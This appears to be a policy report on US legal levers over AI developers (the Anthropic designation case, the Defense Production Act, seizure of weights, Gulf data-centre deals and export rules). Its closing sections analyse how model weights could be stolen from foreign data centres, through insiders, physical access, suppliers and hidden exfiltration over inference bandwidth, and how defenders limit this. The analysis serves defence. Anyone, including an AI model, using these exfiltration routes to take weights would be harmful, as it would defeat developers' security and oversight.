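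On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before the full court ("en banc") if necessary. It argues that the panel turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor. On 18 November the administration urged the court to refuse, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court appears not to have decided by early December. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant a rehearing because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. That is fairly weak evidence, because full courts turn down most such requests.

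The California judgment, in which Lin granted a permanent injunction, has attracted less attention since August. The National Law Review reported no further action after it. According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), the government had already appealed to the Ninth Circuit against her temporary order in March, so it may well contest the permanent injunction too.

### What the Defense Production Act could compel

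Hegseth did not carry out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct industry towards defence needs. The threat implied that Anthropic was essential to national security, so Lin treated it as evidence against the designation of the company as a danger to national security.

The act lets the president require companies to accept defence contracts and perform them before other work. He can also allocate materials, services and facilities on conditions he considers necessary for national defence. Officials usually act through "rated orders", which suppliers must put ahead of commercial business. Anyone who wilfully disobeys can face up to a year in prison or a fine of up to $10,000, and the government can ask a court to enforce the order.

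How far this would help the government depends on what it ordered:

- **An existing model, ahead of other customers.** If Anthropic was short of chips, a rated order could make it serve the Pentagon first and leave commercial users waiting. This is close to how the government ordinarily uses the act.
- **An existing model without the two limits.** The regulations let a supplier reject a rated order if the buyer will not accept its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could argue that its limits are such terms, since they had always applied to its Pentagon work. The government could reply that the president's power to set conditions overrides them. Either side could win.
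- **A retrained model that no longer refuses.** The regulations also let suppliers reject orders for products they do not supply. Anthropic would probably add that forcing it to teach a model different values violates its freedom of speech. The government's case is weakest here.

If the limits on surveillance and weapons exist only in the contract, an order removing them might give the Pentagon what it wanted without any work by Anthropic. If Claude has also learned in training to refuse those tasks, the Pentagon would need a retrained model. It would then depend on engineers who objected to the job, and it might struggle to tell whether they had done it properly.

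The act is poorly suited to keeping a model from the public, because the president can use it to control general civilian distribution only of materials that are scarce and essential to defence. This power fits chips better than software, since a developer can copy a model as often as it likes. The government can also use the act to collect information. In 2023 President Biden used it to make developers report on large training runs and safety tests, under an order that Trump revoked in January 2025.

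Most of the act's powers expire unless Congress renews them, so a president would also need to have a current renewal in place.

### Could the president seize the weights?

The leading case on seizure comes from the Korean War. In April 1952 President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him 6–3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. It held that the president needed authority from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and found that he had none. Congress had considered a seizure power for labour disputes in 1947 and rejected it.

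The Defense Production Act then included a power to requisition property. Truman's lawyers told the Court that this power was too slow for the crisis, and Congress let it lapse in 1953, so a president who sent agents to copy a developer's weights could not rely on it today. A president might try to use some older laws that allow the government to take over plants that refuse certain military orders. But Congress wrote those laws with factories in mind, and it is uncertain whether a data centre or a set of computer files would count as a plant.

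*Youngstown* gives a company less protection when the government only stops buying or using its product than when the government takes the product from it. Anthropic relied on the case to challenge Trump's instruction that federal agencies stop using its products, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that the company had not shown that the president clearly exceeded his constitutional authority. Anthropic did win on its free-speech and due-process claims.

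If Congress did authorise a seizure, the government would still have to pay. The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property for this purpose, so unpublished weights probably qualify.

The amount of compensation would be hard to settle because a government that copies a model's weights leaves the developer with the original. Suppose the model would have earned its developer $10 billion, including $200 million from government customers. If an agency kept its copy secret and stopped paying for the service, the developer might lose close to $200 million. If the copy leaked and competitors could use it, the loss might approach $10 billion. The developer would want compensation for that risk at the start, and the government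 would argue that no leak had happened yet. Taking over the whole company would cost far more, perhaps over $900 billion for Anthropic at its reported valuation, and Congress would have to provide the money.

A developer is less likely to get compensation for a temporary ban. Courts are much more reluctant to find a taking when the government restricts how an owner uses property than when it takes the property away. The developer would probably have a weak claim over the 18-day restriction on Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

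### Secrecy orders on inventions

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the patent office order an applicant to keep an invention secret if a defence agency believes publishing it would harm national security. An order lasts up to a year in peacetime, and officials can renew it. An inventor who breaks it can lose the right to a patent and face up to two years in prison. The act also lets inventors claim compensation.

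This power normally begins with a patent application, so a developer can largely avoid it by not applying. Developers protect their weights by keeping them secret, and weights are a poor subject for a patent because they are a list of numbers. A training method is a more likely target. If a company tried to patent a way of training frontier models with a tenth of the usual chips, an order could stop it from publishing the method but could not make it train a model for the Pentagon.

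### The powers compared

| Power | What triggers it | What it can compel | What it cannot compel | Who can review it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is-informed letter | A BIS finding that particular exports, users or uses pose a risk | A licence before the company gives a controlled item to foreign persons; in practice, a shutdown | Service to the government, or the return of published weights; its application to remote access is in doubt | Federal courts, on narrow grounds |
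| Designation under § 3252 | A risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system | Exclusion from supplying those systems | An end to contractors' unrelated business with the company | Federal district courts, then appeal courts |
| Designation under § 4713 | A risk that "any person" may sabotage or manipulate a product | Removal from the agency's systems and from contractors' work for it | Supply on the government's terms | D.C. Circuit, then the Supreme Court |
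| Defense Production Act | A presidential decision that an order serves national defence | Acceptance and priority for defence orders; reports from companies | Probably not a retrained model; no general civilian ban without scarcity | Federal courts |
| Seizure | An act of Congress that authorises it | Transfer of property in return for just compensation | Transfer on the president's word alone | Federal courts; the Court of Federal Claims on payment |
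| Invention-secrecy order | A patent application and a defence agency's objection | Silence about the invention | Work for the government, or secrecy for a method that nobody tries to patent | The commerce secretary on appeal; courts on compensation |

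## Why is frontier compute being built in the Gulf, and on what terms?

The American government can control AI companies and machines most effectively at home, yet American companies are putting some of their computing power in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia. Two administrations have approved this, on terms that Washington has rewritten several times since 2024. The companies want electricity quickly, Washington wants sales and influence, and the host states want chips they can't get elsewhere. The UAE has the best terms, although part of its access to chips expires in April 2027.

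### What each side wants

A company with enough money for a large data centre may still wait years for electricity. Projects with a combined capacity of about 2,300 gigawatts (GW) are waiting to connect to American grids, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026). In the UAE, state-backed companies plan power stations, transmission lines and much of the demand together. According to the article, competitors will find this coordination harder to copy than cheap energy.

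The UAE still has to build most of the generating capacity for a 5 GW campus. Its data centres used about 3 terawatt-hours in 2025, out of national consumption of about 173. A 1 GW cluster running at full load all year would use almost 9, and a 5 GW campus would use about 44, a quarter of current national consumption. One $6.1 billion project will combine 5.2 GW of solar panels with 19 gigawatt-hours of batteries to supply 1 GW day and night from 2027. A new 1 GW gas plant will also serve data centres. Together, the two projects would supply less than half of the power the campus would need at full load.

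Location is another reason to build in the UAE. Nearly half of the world's population lives within 3,200 kilometres of the country, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). Being closer to users reduces delay, which helps with inference but hardly matters for training. The UAE also has domestic demand. Microsoft (2025) estimated that 59.4% of the population used generative AI, the highest share in the world by Microsoft's own measure.

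Gulf governments can also help pay. *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says* (Cabral, 2026) reports a cost estimate for the Abu Dhabi campus about 50% higher than the one from spring 2025. Spread over 5 GW, $30 billion is $6 million a megawatt, which probably excludes the cost of most of the chips. But American companies are also spending their own money. Microsoft expects to put $15.2 billion into the UAE between 2023 and 2029.

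The most direct benefit to the United States is revenue for American suppliers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimates that Nvidia accounts for about 80% of capital spending by AI infrastructure operators other than the major cloud providers, according to The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity*. At that rate, a Gulf company that spent $10 billion would spend about $8 billion of it on Nvidia products. The UAE has also promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over a decade, its ambassador said in Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026). The two countries also cooperate militarily, and American bases in the region have become more important since the war with Iran began. Because chips are only one part of this bargain, outsiders can't easily tell what the United States received for them.

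The hosts want income that doesn't depend on oil and a place among the countries that matter in AI. The UAE has trained its own models, such as Jais, which works in Arabic, and K2 Think. It wants to supply countries that can't build their own systems with "sovereign AI", meaning systems that a government can run under its own control. It is also applying American models to oil, its main industry. On 2 November 2026 the state oil company ADNOC announced a partnership with OpenAI and G42, Abu Dhabi's state-backed AI company, to help plan oil production and trading, according to UA.News' *Od ropy naftowej po sztuczną inteligencję* (2026).

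Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told the business publication EnterpriseAM that the Gulf will gain autonomy over time by becoming part of America's "global compute footprint", but the Gulf depends on American approvals for its advanced chips. Almost all of them come from Nvidia, and the main alternatives, from AMD and Qualcomm, need the same approvals.

### How much has anyone built?

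The UAE-US AI Campus is a planned 5 GW data centre site near Abu Dhabi. Its first phase, Stargate UAE, is a 1 GW cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank. Press reports often confuse the two. Saudi Arabia's efforts run mainly through Humain, an AI company that the kingdom's Public Investment Fund owns.

| Project | Planned | Under construction or in preparation | Running by early December 2026 |
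|---|---|---|---|
| UAE-US AI Campus | 5 GW | Stargate UAE only | No capacity publicly confirmed |
| Stargate UAE, within the campus | 1 GW | First 200 megawatts (MW) | No capacity publicly confirmed |
| Humain, Saudi Arabia | More than 6 GW by 2034 | An 84 MW project with Nvidia, at the planning stage in October 2026 | No reliable total |
| Microsoft in the UAE | $5.5 billion of capital spending in 2026–29 | Further AI and cloud capacity | By late 2025, chips equivalent to 21,500 Nvidia A100s |

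The buildings for the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE were up by February 2026, and workers were installing the electrical and mechanical systems, according to Zawya's *ALEC says work is progressing on the first 200MW*. In May the ambassador said the first chips had arrived and this capacity would come online "very soon". A month later officials promised 500 MW by the end of the year, according to Zawya's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026). Most other reports give 200 MW, and the higher figure may include another building or be wrong. In late October the National still expected 200 MW in 2026 but said it was unclear how far the work had progressed.

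The rest of the campus is still only planned, and the UAE has been redesigning it as a network of smaller sites since Iranian strikes hit other data centres in March. Data centres across the Middle East now have roughly 1 GW of capacity. Developers are building another 2.2 GW and planning 12 GW more, according to estimates by the property firm JLL reported by EnterpriseAM. Forecasts for 2030 or 2034 are therefore a poor guide to how much computing power is available to rent there now.

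### Will the clusters train frontier models?

None of the companies appears to have announced a plan to train a frontier model in the Gulf. The Commerce Department describes the campus as a base for serving users across the region, which fits inference better than training. Microsoft says it uses its chips in the UAE to offer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. If those models run locally, their weights are already in the country.

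But a 1 GW cluster could train models if the network between its chips were fast enough. American rules do not forbid this, and the July 2026 rule approves chip recipients without distinguishing between training and inference. The redesign is a better reason to expect mostly inference, because a network of smaller sites is better suited to serving customers than to training the largest models.

A developer could also do part of a model's training in the Gulf, such as training a finished model further on Arabic text. This would take far less computing power than the original training run, but it would still require a copy of the weights there.

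### Microsoft's bargain with G42

The first major agreement was between companies, although both governments helped shape it. In April 2024, Microsoft announced that it would pay $1.5 billion for a minority stake in G42 (Microsoft, 2024). Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, joined the board, and G42 agreed to move its data platform to Microsoft's cloud. The two companies also promised a $1 billion fund to train software developers.

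American officials had worried that China might use G42 to reach advanced American technology. In late 2023, G42 said it was cutting ties with Chinese technology firms and selling its investments in China, according to Middle East AI News' *Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment a pivotal moment for G42*. GZERO Media's *Biden, Microsoft, and the United Arab Emirates* cites a New York Times report that the Biden administration "largely orchestrated" Microsoft's deal with G42. Alexis Serfaty of the Eurasia Group, a political-risk consultancy, said there was "no question" that the deal was meant to keep Chinese investment out.

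An "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement" accompanied the investment. Despite its name, this is a binding contract between Microsoft and G42, which they drafted in close consultation with the two governments. It requires both companies to meet or exceed American standards in four main areas:

- cybersecurity and the physical security of sites
- export controls and the transfer of technology
- data protection and responsible use of AI
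- know-your-customer checks, which establish who is renting the computing power

The contract gives Microsoft the right to insist on these standards, and its board seat lets it see some of what G42 is doing. But Microsoft earns money from the partnership, so it has a reason to avoid a public quarrel. The US government's leverage came mainly from export licences, which it could refuse or grant with conditions. Microsoft obtained licences under both Biden and Trump, and says they required substantial work on cybersecurity and national security.

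### The limits that never took effect

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have replaced one-off deals with general limits. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) describes the rule's three tiers of countries. The United States and 18 allies could buy chips almost freely. China and the other restricted countries could expect to be refused. Everyone else, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia, could buy a limited amount.

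For most countries in the middle tier, the limit was 790 million TPP from 2025 through 2027. The most tightly controlled category of chips starts at a TPP of 4,800, so the allowance would have covered about 165,000 chips at that threshold, and far fewer of the newest ones. BIS would normally have approved applications within the allowance and refused those beyond it. Data-centre operators that passed a demanding security review could have received more.

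The rule also let an approved company from the United States or one of the allies place no more than 25% of its AI computing power outside the top tier, and no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country. American companies had to keep at least half of theirs at home. If computing power is roughly proportional to electricity use, a company would have needed more than 14 GW worldwide to own 1 GW in the UAE.

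These limits partly concerned where frontier training could happen. A company based in the middle tier, such as G42, could apply for its own allowance, but BIS set the allowances to keep these companies' clusters about 12 months behind the size it thought the most advanced models would need. The rule also required a licence to export the closed weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations. It directed cloud providers to ask about export plans if they helped a customer from outside the top tier train such a model, according to the unofficial text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025).

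Most of these requirements were due to apply from 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, BIS announced that it would not enforce them and would write a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

### The campus deal and the first large licences

On 15 May 2025, the day the limits would have begun to apply, President Trump and the UAE's president unveiled the 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi. Their governments called the arrangement behind it the "US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership". G42 would build the campus and run it with American companies. The computing power was for large American cloud companies and other approved cloud providers. The two governments promised to tighten know-your-customer checks, and the UAE promised strict measures to stop anyone from diverting the technology.

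The public terms were much vaguer than the Diffusion Rule's. They covered who could use the computing power, but not how many chips the campus could have or how much computing power American companies had to keep in the United States. The governments may have agreed on more detail in private.

Meanwhile exporters still needed licences for each large shipment. In September 2025 Microsoft got permission to send the UAE chips equivalent to 60,400 A100s, an older Nvidia chip. This was almost three times what it had accumulated there under its Biden-era licences. Later that year the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain to each receive the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, a much more powerful Nvidia chip.

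These approvals were large by the standards of the abandoned rule. The ordinary three-year allowance for a whole country would have covered 35,000 chips only if their average TPP was below about 22,600, and a GB300 is probably well above that. Still, a licence covers only a certain quantity and particular recipients, and officials can attach security conditions before they approve the next one.

### What the July 2026 rule allows

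In July 2026 BIS gave standing permission to a list of recipients in the UAE. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) moved the country into Country Group A:5, which receives the most generous exceptions from US licensing. It also removed the UAE from two lists of countries of concern, one for missiles and one for chemical and biological weapons.

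According to the National Law Review's *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* (2026), the rule mainly makes more licence exceptions available to exporters who meet their conditions, so press coverage was too broad in describing military goods and advanced chips as licence-free for the UAE. One of these exceptions, Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), covers many military and dual-use goods. Exporters of advanced chips still need a licence unless the final recipient and every end user are on the approved list.

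| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced chips without a licence? | Other goods under STA? | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | None stated |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None stated |
| G42 and its cloud company, Core42 | Yes | No | 6 April 2027 |
| MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund | No, but BIS intends to review applications favourably | No | Not applicable |
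| Other companies, including state-owned ones | Only if BIS adds them to the list | Only if BIS adds them to the list | Not applicable |

The UAE government's approval to receive advanced chips does not cover state-owned companies. An exporter could send the chips to the defence ministry without a licence, for example, but would need one to supply ADNOC, the state oil company, with its own cluster.

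The rule sets no limit on the number of chips, a major difference from the Diffusion Rule. BIS says the UAE's access will not compromise the construction of data centres in the United States, but gives no test for this. The rule itself also sets no cybersecurity or building standards for the chips, although general bans on dangerous uses and users still apply. The protection of G42's chips may therefore depend on its contract with Microsoft and on promises between the governments.

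BIS justifies its trust in the UAE partly by citing the country's own export controls and an American export-control officer stationed there. The officer works with local authorities to stop smugglers from using the country's ports and free trade links. One officer is a weak safeguard for so much trade, especially if chip shipments increase as planned, but the post gives Washington a regular contact in the country.

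Saudi Arabia has no equivalent status. June Park, a political economist, told EnterpriseAM that its licence "may be ephemeral", because officials can revoke it for a specific product or user. She thinks closer defence ties and a more visible compliance system help explain the UAE's better treatment. Huawei's cloud business has operated in Saudi Arabia since 2023, but some of Abu Dhabi's state funds also still invest in China, so links with China do not clearly distinguish the two countries.

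### Must G42 become American?

The permission for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. According to the rule's explanatory text, they must apply to keep their approved status if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by then. The commerce secretary has 30 days to decide on such an application, after consulting the secretary of state and the national security adviser. To avoid a gap, the companies would probably need to apply by early March.

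The rule does not define becoming a US company. Export-control experts told EnterpriseAM that they had never seen such wording. G42 might only have to register in an American state, or it might have to sell a majority of its shares to an American company. It might also be able to put its most sensitive business under a separate American board. Bloomberg reported in September that G42 had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake, but did not name a buyer.

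Registration alone would be easy but change little, because the same people in Abu Dhabi would still control the company. A majority sale would give Americans real control, but could ruin part of G42's business. G42 tells foreign governments that they can use its data centres and keep legal and political control over their data. American authorities with a warrant can demand data from American companies wherever the companies store it, so Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, thinks American ownership would "fatally compromise" that promise. The promise may already be partly doubtful, since G42 agreed in 2024 to move its data platform to Microsoft, an American company.

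It is also unclear why Washington wrote the clause. It may have wanted to be able to withdraw the permission if technology leaked to China, or to have something to trade in wider economic talks. The administration has bought shares in other strategic companies, so it may even want a stake in G42. Park expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep the permission without restructuring. This seems the most likely outcome, because the rule allows the companies to apply for renewal and both governments have reasons to avoid a break. G42 says only that it already has substantial American ties and will comply with the requirements.

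### Gulf money in American developers

Gulf states have also bought stakes in the companies that build the models. MGX has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and in February 2026 it co-led a $30 billion funding round for Anthropic. Anthropic's other backers include the Qatar Investment Authority and investment vehicles linked to Abu Dhabi's Mubadala and IHC.

The size of these stakes is hard to establish. The documents Anthropic filed on 26 October for a public share sale do not list any Gulf investor with a stake of 5%, the level at which disclosure is required. But existing investors expect Anthropic to be worth at least $1.5 trillion, so even a 4% stake would be worth $60 billion. An investor of that size would be important to any developer that expected to raise more money, even if the investor had no formal power.

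The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies led by the Treasury, can review deals that give foreigners control of an American business. Since 2018 it has also been able to review some smaller investments in businesses that handle critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. When reviewing these investments, it looks at whether the investor would gain a board seat, confidential technical information or a say in important decisions. The president can block a deal or order the investor to sell.

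If an Abu Dhabi fund bought 2% of a developer and asked for a seat on its board, CFIUS could probably review the purchase. It normally couldn't if the fund bought the same shares without any special rights. CFIUS also has no general authority over contracts to rent computing power in Abu Dhabi, or over the influence a fund has because it can refuse to invest again.

Changing G42's registration would not necessarily satisfy CFIUS either. If G42 became a Delaware company but Abu Dhabi still controlled it, CFIUS would treat its American acquisitions as foreign ones. This matters because Core42 is also expanding inside the United States, where it is enlarging a site in New York state from 18 to 60 MW and has leased another 20 MW in Minneapolis.

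Another Gulf investment has raised concerns about corruption. An Abu Dhabi investment vehicle bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, for $500 million. Democratic lawmakers asked whether this had influenced decisions about chips, and said before their midterm victory that they would investigate if they won Congress. The purchase does not prove that anyone traded access to chips for the investment, and there were other reasons to favour the UAE. But the suspicion is hard to dispel because the terms of the chip deals are partly secret.

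### Would refusal have sent the Gulf to China?

Supporters of the deals argue that if the United States refused to sell, the Gulf states would buy from China and come under its influence. G42's history gives this argument some support, because the company gave up Chinese partners and moved towards American technology as a condition of Microsoft's investment. The UAE has since joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative, and promised with eight other partners to safeguard sensitive AI technology. Its ambassador said in May that the country was not hedging.

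But G42 changed course before it received most of its American chips. The prospect of access was enough to persuade it, which suggests that Washington had a strong bargaining position and could have withheld some chips. The Gulf also had limited alternatives. No rival yet matches Nvidia's leading Blackwell chips for training, so China could not have offered an equivalent frontier cluster.

China could have offered something good enough for many ordinary uses, though. Saudi Arabia already hosts Huawei's cloud, and Chinese developers publish capable models that anyone can download. A ministry does not need the best training cluster to translate documents or answer questions from the public. Competition from China is therefore a fairly strong reason to sell the Gulf enough chips for inference, but a much weaker reason to allow 5 GW of the most advanced chips without a numerical limit.

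Critics say the deals send scarce chips abroad, and American leverage with them. Whether the chips are a loss to the United States depends on whether American projects are waiting for chips or for electricity. If a company has 10,000 chips and its Texas site must wait two years for electricity, putting them in Abu Dhabi could give it two extra years of use. If the Texas site has power but no chips, sending them to Abu Dhabi delays it. Long waits for grid connections in the United States make the first case plausible for some projects. Even then, the chips would probably stay in Abu Dhabi once the Texas site was ready.

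Leverage is harder to measure, because the deals make each side depend on the other. The Gulf will want newer chips every few years, and Washington can block their sale. But letting G42's permission lapse would not bring back the chips it already had. The hosts also gain influential American allies, since Microsoft and the private equity firm Silver Lake own shares in G42 and want it to keep its access to chips, and American developers want Gulf investment. Soliman calls this a "genuine lock-in effect" and doubts that a Democratic Congress would reverse the policy. He means this as reassurance, but the lock-in would also make it harder for Washington to enforce its own conditions.

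On balance, the arguments support some sales but not unlimited ones. Selling in stages, with each stage depending on how well the host had protected what it had already bought, would keep much of the benefit. G42's expiry date is a crude version of this, but the July rule includes no criteria for earning a renewal.

### The threatened tax on building abroad

On 20 November 2026 Trump seemed to turn against foreign data centres altogether. He told reporters that American companies building them would face "a tremendous tax", according to AP's *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*. "China will take all of them," he said. The Gulf deals were based on nearly the opposite reasoning, that American data centres abroad are a way to keep China out.

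Trump admitted that he had not yet told his own officials. He also said that his administration would not allow a data centre in Finland, but did not explain how the tax would work or which companies would pay it (Mollman, 2026, *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*). Google had announced a €13 billion investment in Finland in September.

The president probably cannot impose such a tax alone. The Constitution gives the taxing power to Congress, and Trump named no law delegating it to him for this purpose (IBTimes UK, *Can Trump Actually Impose a 'Tremendous Tax' on US Tech Firms*, 2026). A tariff would be a poor substitute because it applies to imports, and a building in Finland is not one. The Supreme Court also held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026) that one of the main emergency-powers laws does not authorise tariffs.

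Trump's tax was still only a threat three days after the announcement, according to TechRadar's *'We're going to keep it all in this country'*. By early December there appeared to be no bill, rule or proposed rate. The threat could still make lenders and companies more cautious. MEED's *Trump tax threat clouds Gulf data centre outlook* (2026) describes it as a new policy risk for a regional pipeline worth $153 billion. Some Gulf companies see an opportunity because they might take over work that American competitors had to give up.

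The administration has an easier way to discourage building in the UAE than a tax, which Congress would have to pass. BIS could take American companies off the July rule's approved list and make them apply for licences again. It issued that rule without advance notice or public comment, and could presumably reverse it the same way. Doing so would upset the companies and the UAE government, which Washington has just rewarded.

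The tax might also penalize G42 for meeting the demand that it become an American company to keep its chips. G42 would presumably not have to pay the tax as an Emirati company building in its own country.

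## Are model weights easier to steal from a data centre abroad?

Model weights can be stolen from a data centre at home or abroad, and whether they are easier to steal abroad depends mostly on the thief. Hosting them abroad makes theft much easier for the host state's intelligence service, because the building, the guards and many of the staff are within its reach. It makes little difference to a criminal gang that works over the internet.

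There appears to be no public case of anyone stealing frontier weights from a foreign data centre, but models have leaked in other ways. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites reports about models from Meta and the French developer Mistral.

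### What changes when the building is abroad

RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, based on written sources and interviews with 32 experts. Location matters least for network intrusion, because a thief can exploit faulty software or stolen passwords from any distance. But a foreign site adds some weak points, such as the local networks that carry its traffic and the connections that staff in the home country use to manage its machines.

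Insiders are a bigger concern. A technician in the host country lives under its laws and often has family there. RAND notes that a state can threaten people with prison and a recruiter can pretend to work for someone else. The developer also has to check a technician's past using local records, which the host's intelligence service may be able to alter.

Hosting abroad affects physical access even more. A foreign spy entering a server room in California has to avoid the American police. In the host country, the police and the spy may work for the same government, and an official inspection could provide cover. A host that openly seizes the cluster poses a different problem. Break-ins happen at American sites too. RAND describes one at a Chicago data centre that was the fourth there in two years.

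Suppliers also need access, to build the halls, service the cooling and replace broken parts. Attackers got into the network of Target, an American retailer, through its heating and air-conditioning system. RAND also cites a report that the attackers behind Stuxnet, the sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme, set up front companies to get one mechanic into the plant. They succeeded even though Iran controlled the site and the territory around it. A foreign data centre is likely to use more local contractors whom the developer does not know, and the host can pressure them or set up its own contractors.

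Two incidents in 2026 show how suppliers can expose AI companies, although neither is known to have involved a foreign data centre. In October, criminals attacked a cloud provider that hosted research machines for Fireworks, an AI infrastructure company. Through the provider they reached those machines and took customer data (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). Earlier in the year, a few contractors at data-labelling companies used a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that nobody took weights in that incident.

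Moving a data centre abroad could make its model weights easier or harder for a third country such as China to steal. Chinese agents might find it easier to recruit technicians where Chinese companies already do business, as Huawei does in Saudi Arabia. But they might find a new, heavily guarded campus harder to enter than an old leased building in Virginia.

The host has a strong reason not to steal the weights, since the US government could refuse it the next generation of chips. But the developer might never notice if the host secretly copied them, and a host with its own cluster could start running the stolen model immediately.

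### RAND's five security levels

RAND sorts defences into five security levels, SL1 to SL5, according to the attackers they should stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Good passwords, a second sign-in check, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded buildings, outside security reviews |
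| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and the company's own staff | Software that lets staff use weights without copying them, approval by more than one person, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | Isolated storage, limits on output built into hardware, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for storage, protection equal to that for top-secret material, eight independent layers |

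RAND warned in 2024 that if AI advanced quickly, adequate security would take much more investment than seemed likely by default. It also judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. It did not grade individual developers.

The experts broadly agreed on the two lowest levels but not on the highest. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The upper levels are therefore informed estimates, and meeting every item on the SL4 list would not prove that a site could keep out a state agency.

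The levels also mostly assume that a foreign state is trying to steal the weights secretly. RAND warns that developers will find it significantly harder to protect weights in countries whose intelligence services use state power on their own soil. By the same reasoning, if a company rebuilt an SL4 site in another country with identical locks and software, the new site might not be SL4 against the host state.

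### Where developers stand

There is little public evidence of which security level (SL) frontier labs have reached. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, estimated that most were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, that a few might be starting on SL4, and that some were well behind. This was a personal estimate, though she is well informed because she co-leads a task force that wants American labs to be able to reach SL5. A 2026 commentary, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, puts frontier companies at roughly SL3 but gives no source for the rating.

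Anthropic has published more detail about its security than most AI developers. In May 2025 it described new protections against non-state thieves, including controls on outgoing data and a requirement that two people authorise certain actions. SL3 has a similar aim. By February 2026 Anthropic had also adopted an SL4 measure that lets only approved programs run, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. Anthropic's limits on outgoing data operated in the network, whereas SL4 requires them in hardware.

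The public version of Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* leaves out some details, partly to avoid helping attackers. This is sensible, but it makes the company's security hard for outsiders to assess.

The first revision of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), published in May 2026, gives developers a detailed security target for AI data centres, but there is no public sign that any of them meets it. The best guess is that the leading developers' own facilities are at about SL3, a level not designed to stop a determined intelligence agency. There is even less evidence about the sites their partners run abroad.

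### How long does it take to copy a model?

Frontier models are very large files, which gives defenders some time to notice a theft. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A thief who could send data out at 1 gigabit a second would need about 2.2 hours to copy it. At 1 megabit a second, the theft would take about 93 days, and defenders would have a good chance of noticing.

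To make weights harder to steal, developers limit how much data can leave a data centre by sending all outgoing traffic through a few controlled points. If only 10 gigabytes can leave, no thief can steal more than 10 gigabytes over the network, as *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out. But a 1-terabyte drive fits in a pocket, and a person who carries one past the guards avoids the limit. The limit therefore gives less protection in a data centre where the guards work for the potential thief.

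A training site can usually work with a tight limit on outgoing data, because for most of a run it needs to send out little more than progress reports and error logs. If other sites will serve the model, the finished weights must leave once, and the developer can plan and supervise that transfer. Training across several sites is harder to protect, because the sites must exchange large amounts of data throughout the run. This would be a problem if anyone trained a frontier model across the network of smaller sites that the UAE is planning.

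An inference site has to send answers to its users all day. Suppose each user receives 50 tokens (fragments of words) a second, or roughly 200 bytes of text. A limit of 1 megabit a second would then allow only 625 people to use the model at once. A site serving a million people at once would need 1.6 gigabits a second. A thief who secretly used 1% of that bandwidth could copy the weights in under six days.

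Defenders can narrow the gap by compressing the answers, since text generally compresses much better than weights. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* also proposes having a weaker model ask the most capable one short questions and then write the full reply. A developer could put the weaker model in the Gulf and keep the stronger one at home. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) suggests checking that every message leaving an inference server matches an incoming request.

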